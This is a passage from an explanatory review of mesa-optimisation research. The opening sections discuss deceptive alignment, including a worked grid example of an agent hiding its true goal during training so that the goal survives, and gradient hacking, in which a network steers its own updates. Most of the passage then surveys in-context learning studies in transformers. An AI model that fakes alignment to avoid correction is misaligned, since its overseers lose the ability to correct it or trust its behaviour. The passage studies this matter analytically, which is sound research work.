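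Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their addition example refutes a plain count over functions, but refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is improbable. To show that, they rely on claims about the biases of training, which their post only sketches. One is that networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But a model that follows instructions already has to reverse its behaviour when someone adds the word "not", so training can produce sharp responses to small cues.

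### Why a wrong goal might survive training

If a network did end up with a wrong goal, we would normally expect further training to correct it wherever that goal led to bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception they call deceptive alignment, in which the network pursues the training objective only to prevent training from changing its real goal.

In their example, training rewards an agent on a three-by-three grid for reaching corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It plays five episodes, the first two in training. If it goes to B during training, an update permanently changes its goal to A. An agent that knows all this can go to B in the first episode and reach it only once in total, or go to A in both training episodes and then to B in the remaining three. The second plan better serves its original goal. The argument needs several premises,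 and small changes to the example show how much depends on each.

**The goal extends beyond the current episode.** An agent that cares only about the present episode goes to B at once, and training corrects it. An agent that also cares about later episodes does better by waiting only if each episode counts for more than about 0.68 of the previous one. If each counts for half as much as the one before, going to B immediately is worth 1 and waiting is worth about 0.44. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would produce such long-term goals, and think it most plausible when the task requires planning across episodes. Population experiments by Krueger and colleagues offer a little support, since their outer loop sometimes led agents to give up reward now for a better position later. But those agents followed simple learned habits and had no model of their own training.

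**The system models its training.** It must have some idea of what training rewards and of how its current behaviour affects what it will be like later. It could learn this because knowing about the training objective helps it score well, or it could infer it from its input. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that reads about current AI methods to forecast technology shares. This premise seems easier to satisfy for a model that learns from large amounts of text, including descriptions of how people train AI systems.

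**The system expects training to change its goal if it misbehaves.** In the original example, the change is certain. Suppose instead that each visit to B during training has an independent probability q of changing the goal. An agent that always goes to B then expects to reach it 1 + (1 − q) + 3(1 − q)² times. This is more than 3 if q is below one third, so an agent that thinks training is unlikely to change its goal has no reason to hide it. Gradient descent usually makes only a small change after one mistake, so it's not obvious that a real system would see a single lapse as a serious threat.

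**The system must expect the threat of modification to end**, either because training stops or because it can prevent further updates. Otherwise, appearing aligned would give it no later opportunity to pursue its own goal. The system need not know exactly when training ends. Hubinger and colleagues note that even an agent that cannot tell which episode it is in may do best by going to B at random some of the time.

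If all of these hold, the goal may be hard to change through training. A fully deceptive system behaves as training requires whatever its real goal is, so small changes to the goal do not affect the loss. Similarly, further training on an example that depended only on w₁ did not change w₂. Hubinger and colleagues say that the goal "crystallises", apart from random drift and any pressure towards shorter or faster programs.

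Training can make the network adopt the intended objective as its own, or the network can learn about that objective as a fact about the world while its own goal stays the same. The order matters a great deal, because a network that learns to model the training objective before updates correct its own goal might start to hide that goal, while a network corrected first would have nothing to hide. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why training might or might not favour a deceptive system. A penalty on running time should count against such a system, because it has to spend computation looking for opportunities to act on its real goal. A penalty on description length may favour it, because it can get information about the training objective from its input and need not store a full description. They regard this analysis as speculative, and it concerns only whether deceptive alignment is possible.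 The evidence from models that people have trained further is a separate matter.

### Could a network steer its own updates?

Deceptive alignment protects a goal by leaving training no bad behaviour to correct. In the more ambitious hypothesis of gradient hacking, a network that models its own training also influences the updates to preserve its goal. Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility in a footnote. In an early example, a network checks its own goal and performs terribly if the goal has changed, which was supposed to make gradient descent less likely to change it. According to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, Hubinger no longer endorses that example.

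A calculation with two parameters shows one way in which it can fail. Let m stand for the goal, with 0 for the network's own goal and 1 for the intended one, and let k be the strength of a smooth penalty for moving away from 0:

loss = (1 − m)² + km²

At m = 0, the penalty and its slope are both zero, so gradient descent starts to raise m however large k is. Once m is above zero, lowering k also reduces the loss, so training weakens the penalty while changing the goal. If k starts at 9 and cannot go below zero, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005 takes about 67,000 steps to remove the penalty. Sign descent, which ignores the gradient's size, takes about 1,800 steps at the same learning rate. Both optimisers eventually remove the old goal, but the choice between them affects how long it lasts.

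Beren Millidge makes the general case in *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023), after trying and failing to construct a toy gradient hacker by hand. He lists five properties of gradient descent that stand in the way:

- It updates every parameter at once. These include the parameters that carry out the interference and all their connections to the rest of the network.
- It moves in the steepest direction, which leaves no slack for trading a worse result in one place against a better one elsewhere.
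- It keeps no account of past or future losses, so a network cannot gain anything by performing well now in exchange for performing badly later.
- It ignores how parameters interact. If changing one part would cause a large loss through another, it makes the change anyway and then repairs the damage.
- It responds only to the slope at the current point, so the threat of a much higher loss nearby has no effect on it.

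Millidge limits the claim to an idealised form of gradient descent and to training on examples drawn independently from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, a network can also influence its training through the data its actions produce. He also accepts that something harmful could last for a whole training run where the loss is very flat, and suggests that better optimisers would make this less likely. *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, which summarises a group's attempt to construct an example, reports neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A few people's failed attempts are fairly weak evidence that gradient hacking is impossible, but they do suggest that it would not happen easily.

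Millidge's argument does not automatically apply to learned update rules. He expects gradient hacking to be easier against methods that just find some way to lower the loss, such as genetic algorithms, than against one that takes the steepest path. A learned rule need not take the steepest path either, and with VeLO the loss sometimes rises for a while. Anyone using such a rule as a base optimiser would have to recheck Millidge's five properties for that rule.

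## Which optimisers have been found inside trained transformers?

The clearest cases are small transformers that learned to fit a linear model to examples in their input. Researchers first worked out by hand how a single layer could do this, then trained layers of the same kind and compared them with the hand-derived solution. These optimisers are much simpler than the ones Hubinger and colleagues worried about in 2019, but they have biases, and researchers can often tell where a bias came from.

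### One attention layer, one gradient step

An attention layer updates each token (an item of the input) using information from the others. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, it compares that token's query with all the keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match it more closely. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention leaves out softmax and uses the dot products of the query and keys as the weights.

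Suppose the input contains n examples, each a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new input x_query with no y. One way to fill the gap is to fit a linear model, y = w · x, by reducing the squared error

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0, the gradient is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. A single step of size η from there gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the model's prediction is

(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one linear attention layer can compute this sum. The keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, the query is x_query, and the layer's output weights supply the factor η/n. The network's own weights don't change, and the layer never computes w separately.

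Suppose a prompt has two examples, with inputs x = (1, 2) and outputs y = (2, 4), and a query of 3. Each output is twice its input, so the right answer is 6. With η = 0.4, the layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 6. If every x and y in the examples is doubled, the right answer is still 6 because the outputs are still twice the inputs, but the layer computes 0.2 × (4 × 2 + 8 × 4) × 3 = 24.

A step of 0.4 is right only if the average of x² is 2.5, as it was at first. Once the inputs double, the average is 10 and the right step is 0.1. In a trained layer, base training sets the step size η to whatever works best on the training tasks, so it suits only inputs of about the same size as the ones in those tasks. This bias is emergent because nobody chose the step size or intended it to suit only those inputs.

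### Comparing trained weights with the construction

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses this distinction.

To test it, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems. Most experiments used ten examples per problem, each with ten inputs between −1 and 1 and one noise-free output. Every training step used new problems, so the layer could not memorise answers. For comparison, they built a layer by hand from the formula and chose the η that worked best on 10,000 problems.

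On 10,000 further problems, the trained and hand-built layers made almost the same predictions, and their predictions changed in almost the same way when the query changed. Since different algorithms can agree on familiar problems, the researchers also looked for differences elsewhere:

- **In the weights.** Doubling one of the layer's matrix products and halving another has no effect on its output, so they corrected for such differences in scale. The trained weights then matched the construction, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss.
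- **On unfamiliar problems.** When they widened the range of the inputs or enlarged the true coefficients, both layers got worse by the same amount. With larger inputs the loss rose steeply, as the doubling example would suggest.
- **Under repetition.** They applied the trained layer many times in a row, although it had learned to take only one step. Once they had damped the steps, its loss fell exactly as it did under repeated gradient descent.

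Plain gradient descent no longer fitted networks with more layers. A network that applied the same layer twice did better than two gradient steps, and a variant called GD++ described this network well. Before each step, GD++ replaces every input x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where X contains all the inputs in the prompt and γ is a number to be tuned. This makes the curvature of the loss more even. In the example above, setting γ = 0.01 shrinks the original inputs by 5% and the doubled ones by 20%. The average of x² then differs between the two sets by a factor of about 2.8 instead of 4, so the bias towards one input size weakens but remains.

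When the transformer had five layers with separate weights, GD++ matched its behaviour closely only if η and γ were set separately for each layer. Even then, averaging GD++'s weights with the network's now raised the loss. The match was also worse with softmax and the other parts of a standard transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, and expect them to explain only part of in-context learning.

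*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method (one that uses curvature), not gradient descent. How fast the error shrinks can help distinguish the two. On linear regression, gradient descent reduces the error by a roughly constant factor at each step, while a typical second-order method squares the error at each step once it is small. An error of 0.5 takes 31 halvings to reach about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but only five squarings. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so on both accounts plain gradient descent is the wrong description of deeper transformers.

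### Learning from sequences

The regression experiments gave the network inputs already arranged as examples and rewarded it for learning from them. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* removed this help by training networks only to predict the next item of a sequence. In the simplest case, each sequence had a new matrix that turned each item into the next, with some noise. To predict well, a network had to estimate that matrix from the items so far.

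A single linear attention layer again learned to reproduce one gradient step almost exactly. The best match started from a nonzero point, which the model had also learned during base training, as in MAML. Base training therefore set both the inner optimiser's starting point and its step size, and both can bias its answer when the sequence is short.

Deeper networks were harder to interpret. In linear networks with several layers, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) with 16 numbers with almost no loss in performance, but the resulting formula was too convoluted to match to a known algorithm. They then used probes, simple linear models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state. From later layers, the probes recovered better predictions of the next item and better versions of the curvature-corrected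 input that the hypothesised algorithm would need.

Standard seven-layer softmax transformers gave similar probe results. Their errors also fell with sequence length almost exactly as the hypothesised algorithm's did, though the researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy rather than to imitate the network. This is weaker evidence than a match between weights, because a probe can find information that the network never uses and different algorithms can have similar error curves.

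These networks also learned to copy each item next to the one after it, which turned the sequence into pairs to learn from. This copying caused errors when the researchers froze a network and gave it regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, because the network paired each y with the next x as well as each x with its own y. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4 gives the pairs 1→2, 2→2 and 2→4, and the middle pair is spurious. The true slope is 2, but the best-fitting slope for all three pairs is 14/9, or about 1.56.

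The error even rose for a while as the network saw more examples, which sometimes happens in large language models too. The researchers found the same rise when they ran ordinary least squares on the overlapping pairs, so the pairing was enough to cause it. Freezing the rest of the network and training a single separator token to go between examples improved the results considerably. The pairing is an emergent bias of the inner optimiser that persisted on a new kind of task, but a small change to the input largely made up for it.

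### Other architectures, other algorithms

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, extended the analysis to classification and to softmax attention. They show that the formula for one gradient step carries over to classification if each yᵢ marks the example's class. With softmax, and with inputs of length one, the weight on each example becomes proportional to

exp(xᵢ · x_query / σ²)

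This amounts to kernel gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on a more flexible model. The width σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance.

The width can change which class softmax attention predicts. Suppose the query is identical to one example of class A, and three examples of class B each lie 60 degrees away from it, so their dot products with the query are 0.5. Linear attention gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 1.5, so it predicts B. Softmax attention with σ² = 1 also predicts B, with scores before normalisation of about 2.7 for A and 4.9 for B. With σ² = 0.1, it predicts A, because the scores become about 22,000 for A and 445 for B.

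Softmax also divides by the total weight, which makes the effective step smaller when many examples lie near the query. Dragutinović and colleagues separated these effects by comparing versions that each had only one of them. A trained layer with σ² fixed at 1 gained little from the adjustable step. Kernel gradient descent with the best width and a fixed step was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its predictions were less confident, so its loss was higher. The architecture provides the exponential weighting, but training finds the width, and the best width varied with the number of input dimensions.

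Training on this task could also produce either of two strategies. Usually the layer attended to the examples most like the query and copied their labels. Sometimes it attended to the least similar examples and ruled out their labels. The kernel result describes the first strategy, so even in a one-layer model with a known architecture, we have to inspect the trained weights to know which optimiser it learned.

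Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, reads tokens one at a time and updates a running state. In *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain assumptions, a Mamba layer trained on linear regression ends up with the update

h ← αh + (1 − α)β yᵢxᵢ

where h is its estimate of the coefficients and α and β are constants. They call this a variant of online gradient descent, which learns from one example at a time. It is a loose variant, since the update pulls h towards βyᵢxᵢ without checking how well h already predicts yᵢ. The bound on the expected loss still halves when the number of examples doubles, much as it does for transformers.

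This update gives more weight to recent examples. With N examples, α is 2^(−1/N), so the oldest one counts a little over half as much as the newest. If we apply these weights to the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), swapping their order lowers the prediction by about 19%, while the linear attention formula gives the same answer in either order. Jiang and colleagues fixed the parameter that determines α instead of training it, so the strength of this preference comes from their assumption and did not emerge in training. If that parameter were trained, a Mamba layer might weight recent examples more or less heavily.

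### How many tasks the network sees

The regression studies drew a new problem every time. A network trained on a limited number of tasks can instead memorise them all. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, varied the number of tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains, each of which moves randomly between ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

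The network can predict the next state well in two ways. It can use the frequencies in the sequence so far. If A has come up ten times and B followed it seven times, the network can predict B after A with a probability of about 70%. This works for any chain. It can also work out which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities. This needs a shorter sequence but fails on a chain it wasn't trained on.

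| Number of training chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below a first threshold | To identify the chain and recall its probabilities |
| Between the thresholds | To count transitions at first, before recall takes over |
| Above a second threshold | To count transitions, with no later switch to recall |

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind these strategies by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. For counting, the first layer records which state came before each one. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what came next, a mechanism called an induction head. For recall, the second layer pools information from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain. This summary changes how later parts of the network respond.

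They attribute the first threshold to a race between circuits, in which the first to form takes over. The second seems to depend on how many chains the network can store, though the evidence for this is less direct. Designers who choose K for convenience may unintentionally determine which algorithm the network learns.

Neither strategy is gradient descent, so a transformer that learns from its input need not contain a gradient-based optimiser. The kind of data also matters. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* compared two methods on continuous data: finding the most similar past items and fitting a linear model. As the items gained dimensions, the first method became much less accurate, while the second hardly changed. An induction head relies on finding matches, which is easy with ten discrete states but hard with long lists of continuous numbers. The gradient-descent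 results come from settings with unlimited new tasks and linear rules to discover, which favour such an algorithm.

### Building the optimiser in

If training tends to produce a least-squares solver, designers could just supply one. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* introduced a "mesa-layer" that finds the linear model with the best fit to all the keys and values so far, subject to a penalty on large weights. When keys, values and queries are single numbers, its output is

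query × Σ(value × key) / (Σ key² + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the earlier example gives 3 × 10/5 = 6, and the doubled version gives 3 × 40/20 = 6. Dividing by Σ key² removes the bias towards one input size. With λ = 1, the answers are 5 and about 5.7, so the penalty adds a bias of its own towards small answers. This one is designed.

The first mesa-layer had to process tokens one at a time, which made it about ten times slower to train in a 400-million-parameter model. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced its solver with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative way to solve linear equations, which can handle many tokens in parallel. They also let the layer gradually forget old tokens, and trained language models with up to a billion parameters, usually with 30 solver steps per token.

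| | Trained linear attention | MesaNet's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loss | Squared error, if training happens to find it | Squared error plus a penalty, set by the designers |
| Solver | A gradient step whose size training determines | Conjugate gradient, set by the designers |
| What the layer fits to what | Learned keys and values | Learned keys and values |
| Weight on older tokens | The same for all, in the basic version | Learned, and dependent on the text |

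MesaNet's designers fixed the method of optimisation, but base training still determines what each layer optimises for, because the keys and values define the regression problem. The researchers make this point when they relate their work to mesa-optimisation.

They compared MesaNet with a transformer and with other recurrent models. All models had the same overall structure, the same number of parameters and the same training data in the same order, and each had its own tuned learning rate. With a billion parameters, the average scores in per cent were:

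| Type of task | MesaNet | Best other recurrent model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs a long context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning that needs little context | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Recalling information from the input | 41.8 | 40.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words, given 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

The middle column leaves out a hybrid that also contains mesa-layers. MesaNet predicted text about as well as the transformer on average, but better early in a sequence and worse later. The large gap in recall makes sense because a transformer can look up any earlier token, while MesaNet has to compress them all into a fixed-size state. MesaNet also needs more computation than other recurrent models. Letting the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough cut the average number of steps from 30 to about nine with no loss of performance.

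The main safety argument for this approach is that an optimiser people wrote is easier to inspect than one they have to find. In a standard transformer, researchers needed probes to argue that seven layers together perform something like least squares. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* suggests that a single layer with a known optimisation problem would be easier to interpret. MesaNet gives some support to this. Von Oswald and colleagues could see how hard each head's problem was for the solver, and found that in every layer only one or two heads had problems that got harder with longer text.

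A built-in optimiser might also make it less useful for the network to develop another one, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019. But this helps only if the engineered version performs well enough that people want to use it, and MesaNet has weak recall. A second optimiser could also still develop, because MesaNet's layers alternate with ordinary network layers that training can use for anything. Someone inspecting the network would know that a head is minimising a squared error, but would still have to find out what the keys and values mean, and therefore what that error measures.

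### Is fitting examples the kind of optimising that matters?

Some alignment researchers see the results on linear attention as the first demonstrations of mesa-optimisation. Others think the term is misleading here, for two reasons.

One objection to calling the layer an optimiser is that it can't change its objective. It computes a fixed formula that happens to equal a gradient step on squared error, without taking the gradient of a loss. For absolute error, a step from zero would give (η/n) Σ sign(yᵢ)(xᵢ · x_query), which is 1.8 in the original example instead of 6. The layer can't switch to this formula, because its values are linear in yᵢ and the sign function is not. Critics argue that if such a layer counts as an optimiser, so does any program, since we can always find some function that its output maximises, which is the bottle-cap problem again. The 2019 definition requires an internal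 search and an explicitly represented objective, but for the single layer, the loss appears only in the researchers' derivation.

Those who defend the label reply that it is hard to say how much flexibility an optimiser needs. One circuit might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, and another might optimise a different loss after someone edited one of its parameters. Neither could optimise an arbitrary objective, but both seem closer to an optimiser than the single layer does. MesaNet's layer is also an in-between case. It runs an iterative solver on an explicitly defined problem, and the problem changes with the keys and values, but the layer can only minimise a squared error.

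The objection also limits what the results explain about language models. A language model often has to work out from the prompt what the user wants, so it may have to infer the objective as well as the answer. A layer whose formula fixes the objective as squared error cannot explain how a model infers one.

The other objection is that these optimisers aim only to fit a temporary model to the input text. They don't predict the effects of their outputs or prefer some outcomes to others, so they have no reason to gain resources or hide a goal from training. Defenders of the label accept this, but point out that a definition restricted to power-seeking systems would exclude gradient descent, which is generally called an optimiser.

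The two sides disagree more about terminology than about the evidence. For small transformers on regression problems, these experiments make it hard to maintain that training never finds an optimisation algorithm, or always finds something simpler. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* describes its result as a toy model of mesa-optimisation. A sceptic can still hold that training favours inner objectives about fitting data over objectives about the world. Evidence against that view would require a network that represents the consequences of its possible outputs, compares them by some objective, and acts differently when researchers change that objective inside it. None of the transformers, Mamba layers or MesaNets described here does this.

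## Do inner optimisers last as training continues?

Base training continues after an inner optimiser forms, and another procedure may turn out to give a lower loss. Researchers have studied this mainly through in-context learning in small transformers. In many of their experiments, the network copies a label from a similar example in its input, which is simpler than the gradient steps described earlier. These experiments show whether a learning procedure inside a network lasts, though the procedure is often not strictly an optimiser.

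### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers a task they could solve in two ways. Each input contained eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then a ninth picture to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

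To test for in-context learning, the researchers gave the characters random new labels of 0 or 1, so memorised labels don't help and guessing gets 50%. To test for in-weights learning, they removed all matching pictures from the context.

Singh and colleagues trained networks for up to 50 million steps. Their main network had 12 layers and internal vectors of 64 numbers. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, while in-context learning was still improving. In the longer runs, in-context learning peaked and then gradually disappeared, even though it was enough to solve every training example. The training loss kept falling and accuracy on training inputs was 100%, so neither measure revealed the decline.

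| Change to the set-up | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider internal vectors | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More pictures of each character | Higher peak up to a point, but faster decline |
| Moderately uneven character frequencies | Later peak, slower decline |
| Extremely uneven character frequencies | Never appeared |

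The researchers also replaced the pictures with token vectors from LLaMA language models. In-context learning was harder to produce with these vectors, but when it did appear, it always faded.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, kept in-context learning from declining for as long as training ran. In-weights learning faded instead, which suggests that the in-context solution needs smaller weights. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed. Penalising only the attention layers didn't help, but penalising only the ordinary network layers or the image encoder did. Earlier work had found memorised information in those network layers, so the result fits the idea that memorising displaces in-context learning.

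### What takes its place

Accuracy on the in-weights test rose only very slowly as in-context learning disappeared, which was puzzling. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a hybrid strategy had taken over. They used a two-layer transformer with only attention layers, 12,800 characters, and two labelled pictures before each query.

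Suppose that in training, character X always has the label 24 and character Y the label 25. If the query is X, different contexts separate the strategies:

| Context | Answer from the context | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | 24, which is not on offer |
| X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 |
| A is 24, B is 7 | None, as X is missing | 24, which is on offer |
| A is 3, B is 7 | None, as X is missing | 24, which is not on offer |

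After in-context learning had faded, the network chose the right label from the two options 98.7% of the time in the third case. In the fourth case, it chose the right label from all 12,800 only 0.08% of the time, even after a run 16 times as long. It had memorised which label belonged to which character, but could almost never produce a label that was missing from the context. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

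Both strategies use the second layer to find a label and copy it, but they use the first layer differently. For in-context learning, the first layer links each label to the picture before it, as part of the induction head described earlier. In the hybrid strategy, the first layer attends from each label to itself, so the second layer can look for the label that was paired with the query in training, regardless of which picture is next to it.

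Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different stages of the same run. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, its behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they kept the first layer fixed from some stage onward, the behaviour stopped changing, so the switch took place in the first layer.

The shared layer also helps to explain why in-context learning appeared at all. A new network learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve. It learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training using the hybrid strategy. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked, but only if they took it after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. The hybrid strategy doesn't need in-context learning. It developed almost as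 usual when the researchers blocked the first-layer connections that in-context learning requires.

### A small model of the race

Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with four vectors trained by gradient descent. Vector a belongs to in-context learning, d to the hybrid strategy, and b and c to both. The loss is

(in-context error + μ) × hybrid error + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

The in-context error is small when the product of the vectors a, b and c is close to a target. The hybrid error works the same way, with d in place of a. Because the two errors are multiplied, either strategy can do the task. The constant μ gives the hybrid strategy an advantage in the long run, and the last term penalises having both a and d. In the simulation, μ and α were both 0.1. Vector d had 160 entries and the others had 20 each, which made d slower to learn.

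We can see why the first strategy fades by assuming that b and c are already right and treating a and d as single numbers with a target of 1:

loss = ((1 − a)² + μ)(1 − d)² + αa²d²

If in-context learning is complete and the hybrid strategy hasn't started, then a = 1, d = 0 and the loss is μ, which is 0.1 here. The slope with respect to d is −2μ, so gradient descent raises d. Once d is above zero, the last term starts to reduce a, and this continues until a = 0, d = 1 and the loss is zero. If μ is zero, the loss and its slope are zero from the start, so in-context learning stays.

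This suggested that in-context learning might last if the hybrid strategy lost its advantage. In the original task, the matching picture in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character. Singh and colleagues replaced it with the exact picture used as the query. This made the match easier to find, but memorising was no easier or harder because each character still had 20 pictures. In-context learning then lasted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. The evidence from the larger network is weaker because in-context learning fades more slowly there, and the comparison run had not lost it completely either.

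### When memory becomes more accurate

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, give a more general account of when one strategy replaces the other. Their theoretical model combines two predictors:

prediction = s × in-weights prediction + (1 − s) × in-context prediction

The in-weights predictor uses only the query and keeps a separate estimate for each possible query. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. The gate s lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every input. Chan and colleagues prove that a suitable gradient-based method learns to set s almost as well as if the better predictor for each input were known from the start.

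The in-weights predictor improves with more exposures to an item. The in-context predictor is useful much earlier, but irrelevant labels in the context limit how low its error can go. Suppose, for illustration, that the in-context error is always 5% and the in-weights error is 1/n after n exposures to an item (the theory gives a slightly different rate for the loss used in practice). The errors are equal at 20 exposures, and the in-weights predictor is better after that.

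An item that appears once in every 1,000 training examples reaches 20 exposures after about 20,000 examples, while one that appears once in a million takes about 20 million. After a million examples, the model should answer from memory for the common item and from the context for the rare one. In-context learning fades item by item, and if training continues forever, it eventually disappears even for the rare items.

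In-context learning fades only if in-weights learning becomes more accurate. If the inputs are so noisy that the in-weights error never falls below 10%, in-context learning stays more accurate however long training lasts. Chan and colleagues found this pattern in two-layer transformers. With moderate noise, in-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones. With twice as much noise, it never faded. Raising the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 delayed the fading but didn't prevent it.

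The theory does not fully explain the 2023 experiment, in which either strategy could reach perfect accuracy. Chan and colleagues do not resolve that case, and they found examples in which in-context learning lasted when both strategies could do equally well. But strategies with equal accuracy can differ in loss. A network that gives the right label a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01, and at 99.99% the loss is about 0.0001, though both answers count as correct. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that attention can't match pictures perfectly, which would leave in-context learning with a slightly higher loss. The later result with identical pictures supports this.

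### Several algorithms, or one unfinished one

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in transformers trained on the Markov chain task described earlier. With 128 training chains, predictions for new chains improved sharply after about 600 steps, when an induction head formed. Predictions for new chains then got worse, while those for the training chains did not.

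The researchers describe four algorithms that the network could use: the transition counting and recall described earlier, and versions of both that rely only on how often each state occurs. A weighted mixture of the four matched the network's predictions almost exactly, and the weights changed during training. However, this fit does not prove that the network contains four separate circuits.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that the same pattern can arise without competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon tested kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features, on in-context linear regression with a limited set of training tasks.

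Suppose the only training tasks are y = x and y = 3x, and a prompt contains four examples of a new task, y = 2.4x, each with x = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best predictor for the training tasks, a memorising solution, gives a slope of 3.00 because the examples fit y = 3x much better than y = x. Ridge regression, a general solution that is the best predictor when slopes come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, gives 2.26. Because the memorising solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, a network can handle the new task well only if training has not fully reached that solution.

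Turnbull and Simon show that the general solution is approximately a simpler version of the memorising one. As the number of training examples grows, kernel regression first learns the average task, then roughly the general solution, and finally the details needed to memorise. They checked these predictions with up to 50,000 examples and rely on theory beyond that. In transformers, they substantially delayed memorisation by removing statistical patterns beyond the mean and covariance from the training tasks, without changing the number of tasks.

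In-context learning can therefore fade without competition between circuits. Competition can still be the cause in a particular transformer, and the weight-swapping experiments are good evidence that it was the cause in the two-layer network.

### Signs of fading in language models

The experiments described so far used artificial tasks. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) examined saved versions of real language models from different stages of training. They mainly asked whether a model can use context to handle a token whose vector carries no learned information, an ability they call structural in-context learning. For example, a reader can tell from its position in "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun.

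The researchers first tested the MultiBERTs, public reproductions of the language model BERT. They used a probe to distinguish nouns from adjectives based on the model's internal state. When they replaced the nouns and adjectives with random vectors, the probe's accuracy rose early in training, then fell to chance. They also put real words in the wrong positions, as in "the happy is dog". As training continued, the model's internal state came to reflect a word's usual part of speech more than its position.

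The random-vector result could partly reflect the probe, which the researchers had trained on ordinary words and which may fail on unusual inputs. Their test of Pythia-1.4B needed no probe because the model generates text. Pythia had to complete an argument of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …". When X was a token the model had never seen, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect. Pythia could still follow the argument, but no longer with unfamiliar tokens.

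### Making a network forget

Anand and colleagues tried to preserve structural in-context learning with active forgetting, a method from Chen and co-authors. Every 1,000 steps, they reset all the token vectors to random values. The network couldn't rely on information stored in those vectors, so it had to keep using the context. Small transformers trained this way were nearly perfect on unseen tokens, but they could no longer memorise facts about common ones.

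They therefore introduced temporary forgetting, which stops the resets after an initial period. The network kept its in-context strategy for rare and unseen tokens and could also memorise common ones. L2 regularisation had preserved ordinary in-context learning in the 2023 study, but it did not preserve structural in-context learning. Under the definitions used here, the in-context strategy emerges from training, but its persistence is designed.

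A related method worked on an existing model, GPT-2 large. Anand and colleagues trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, temporarily replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors. Accuracy on the argument task with unseen tokens rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. The same training without random vectors left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. They tested one model on one simple task, and they call the result a proof of concept.

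### Lost, or no longer used?

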